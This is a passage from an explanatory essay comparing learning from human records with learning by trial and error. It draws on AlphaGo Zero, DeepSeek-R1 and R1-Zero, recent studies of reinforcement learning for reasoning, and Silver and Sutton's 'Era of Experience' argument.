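plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, so the program produces its own labels, and they get better as it learns.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The new program also had a better network, so this result does not isolate the effect of training without human games. In separate tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

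For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on games that people had played on an internet server. This human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3% right against 49.0%. Even a larger self-taught network that trained for 40 days reached only 51.3%. Ranking the two players by how well they predicted good human moves would have put the weaker one first.

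The human-trained network in that experiment only imitated people. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then played against itself. It beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games had not kept it at a human level. It then lost 89 games to 11 to the larger AlphaGo Zero, which used the same learning algorithm and network design. Master also relied on some hand-written features, so the human games may not be the reason it lost.

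AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred previously unknown variations. Human beginners meet "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them only late in training. The overlap with human play suggests that much of the human record describes the game itself, not just its players' habits.

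AlphaGo Zero's own games were also a selected sample, though the selection depended on who won rather than on which moves people liked. The best version so far generated the games, and a new version replaced it only after beating it in more than 55% of 400 test games. Positions that only weak players reach would have become rare, and the researchers added random variation so the program would keep trying unlikely moves.

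### Language models with and without worked solutions

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same pretrained model. The company trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but first trained R1 on several thousand worked solutions.

For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, which is essentially 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then compares it with the rest of the group:

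$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, without showing the model how to solve the problem. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, because it checked its steps and tried other approaches more often.

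The table shows R1-Zero's scores beside those of R1 at three stages of its training.

| | R1-Zero | R1 after worked solutions | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
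| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

Guo and colleagues had suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model explores. The scores on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, and on GPQA fit that suspicion, but comparing R1-Zero with R1 is a poor test of it. The worked solutions came from R1-Zero itself. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results. People therefore changed mostly the style. R1 also went through later stages that R1-Zero did not, including a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance.

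Both models started with human records. The pretrained model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. People also chose the problems. The 26,000 mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, and DeepSeek left out proofs because a program could not easily check them.

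### What trial and error adds to pretraining

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it will almost certainly fail on the first one, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this fact to test whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already write, but less likely to produce some rare ones.

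The formula for $A_i$ explains part of this. When all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by supplying worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, then applying reinforcement learning, and repeating the process three times. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the pretrained models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. A few outside solutions helped the models explore, the opposite of what DeepSeek had feared.

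In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories that took two to ten operations to solve, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length improved the models' first attempts but did not widen the range of such problems they could solve. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, did help them solve harder problems than before.

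They also varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of a second kind of story, always in its simplest form. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skill over to that kind of story. At 1% it succeeded, even on stories that needed 20 operations. What people put into the pretraining data affects what a model can later discover by trial and error, but a small amount of relevant data may be enough.

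Pretraining also affects how good the rewards have to be. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models, which pretraining had prepared well for mathematics and science, could learn those subjects from few problems or partly wrong rewards. Llama models, which lacked that preparation, could not learn them this way.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that trial and error will matter far more in future. The argument of Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, has five main premises:

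1. Imitating people cannot take AI far beyond them in fields such as mathematics and science, and the most useful human data will soon run out.
2. An agent, meaning a system that acts, can generate new data that keep improving as it gets better.
3. Agents will learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own observations and actions, instead of from short conversations.
4. Their rewards can come from the consequences of what they do, instead of from people's opinions beforehand.
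5. They can then test inherited ideas against the world and find ways of reasoning that people do not use.

Silver and Sutton conclude that experience will eventually far outweigh human data. The Go results support their first premise, but only for pure imitation. For the second, they cite AlphaProof, a program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. The third premise is mainly a forecast. The fifth somewhat understates the value of human text, since a model trained on accounts of experiments can also learn which inherited ideas failed.

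The fourth premise distinguishes human feedback that predicts a result from feedback that reports one. An expert who judges a cake only by its recipe may reject a good idea, whereas people who eat the cake can report how it tastes. Training on ratings mostly uses predictions, and Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate.

Somebody still has to decide which results count when a system learns from its own actions. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine some of the world's many measurable signals, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, to suit a user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the mixture if she is dissatisfied. People would still set the goal, and a badly chosen reward could favour more steps on an injured knee.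 But setting a goal differs from choosing examples because it doesn't specify how to reach the goal, just as the rules of Go determine who has won without specifying which moves a player should choose.

Human judgement is harder to replace where nobody can write a reliable check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards from rule-based checks with rewards from a model of human preferences. The checks improved reasoning, but their gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from preference rewards. Training on open-ended requests with preference rewards also greatly improved reasoning and coding.

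Gopnik's remark about photographs applies in a similar way here, because people designed the games and coding tests on which these methods do best. Go has complete rules, a definite end and a winner, and AlphaGo Zero could use the rules to simulate the result of any move exactly. No such simulator exists for a kitchen with a dripping tap. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move beyond closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended, real-world ones. They expect newer agents to do so, partly because these start with broad abilities learned from human text. AlphaProof and R1-Zero both started from human work, so neither learned from experience alone.

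### What it means to generalise differently

The last premise of the argument about curated data is that a learner generalises differently from human records than from raw experience. This could mean that experience leads to new strategies, and AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar corner sequences are a clear example. But a model that starts from human records can also do more than repeat them. By late 2026, AI systems that had started from human text had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The proofs don't show how much the systems owed to human text and how much to later trial and error.

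There is much less evidence that learning from experience makes a system more robust in unfamiliar conditions. AlphaGo Zero played its matches on the same board and under nearly the same rules as in training, and Silver and colleagues list the rules and the 19-by-19 grid among the things that people would have to replace before the program could learn another game. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one answer and followed instructions poorly. A player that has played only against versions of itself may also be unprepared for an opponent who plays strangely.

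A learner needs far fewer examples when it learns from human records than when it learns from its own actions. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained a language model to diagnose faults in simulated training runs of AI systems. Learning from 1,200 worked examples raised its score on the harder cases from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning without the examples raised it only to 0.314. Reinforcement learning after the examples added only modest gains when conditions changed.

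Fifteen steps is a very short trial compared with R1-Zero's training, which took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempted answers. A program can make that many attempts at mathematics problems or games of Go because each one is quick and failure does almost no harm. Silver and Sutton themselves note that actions in the real world take time, and that drug trials can't be completed overnight. In such fields, a learner without human records would have to spend years repeating mistakes that people have already written down.
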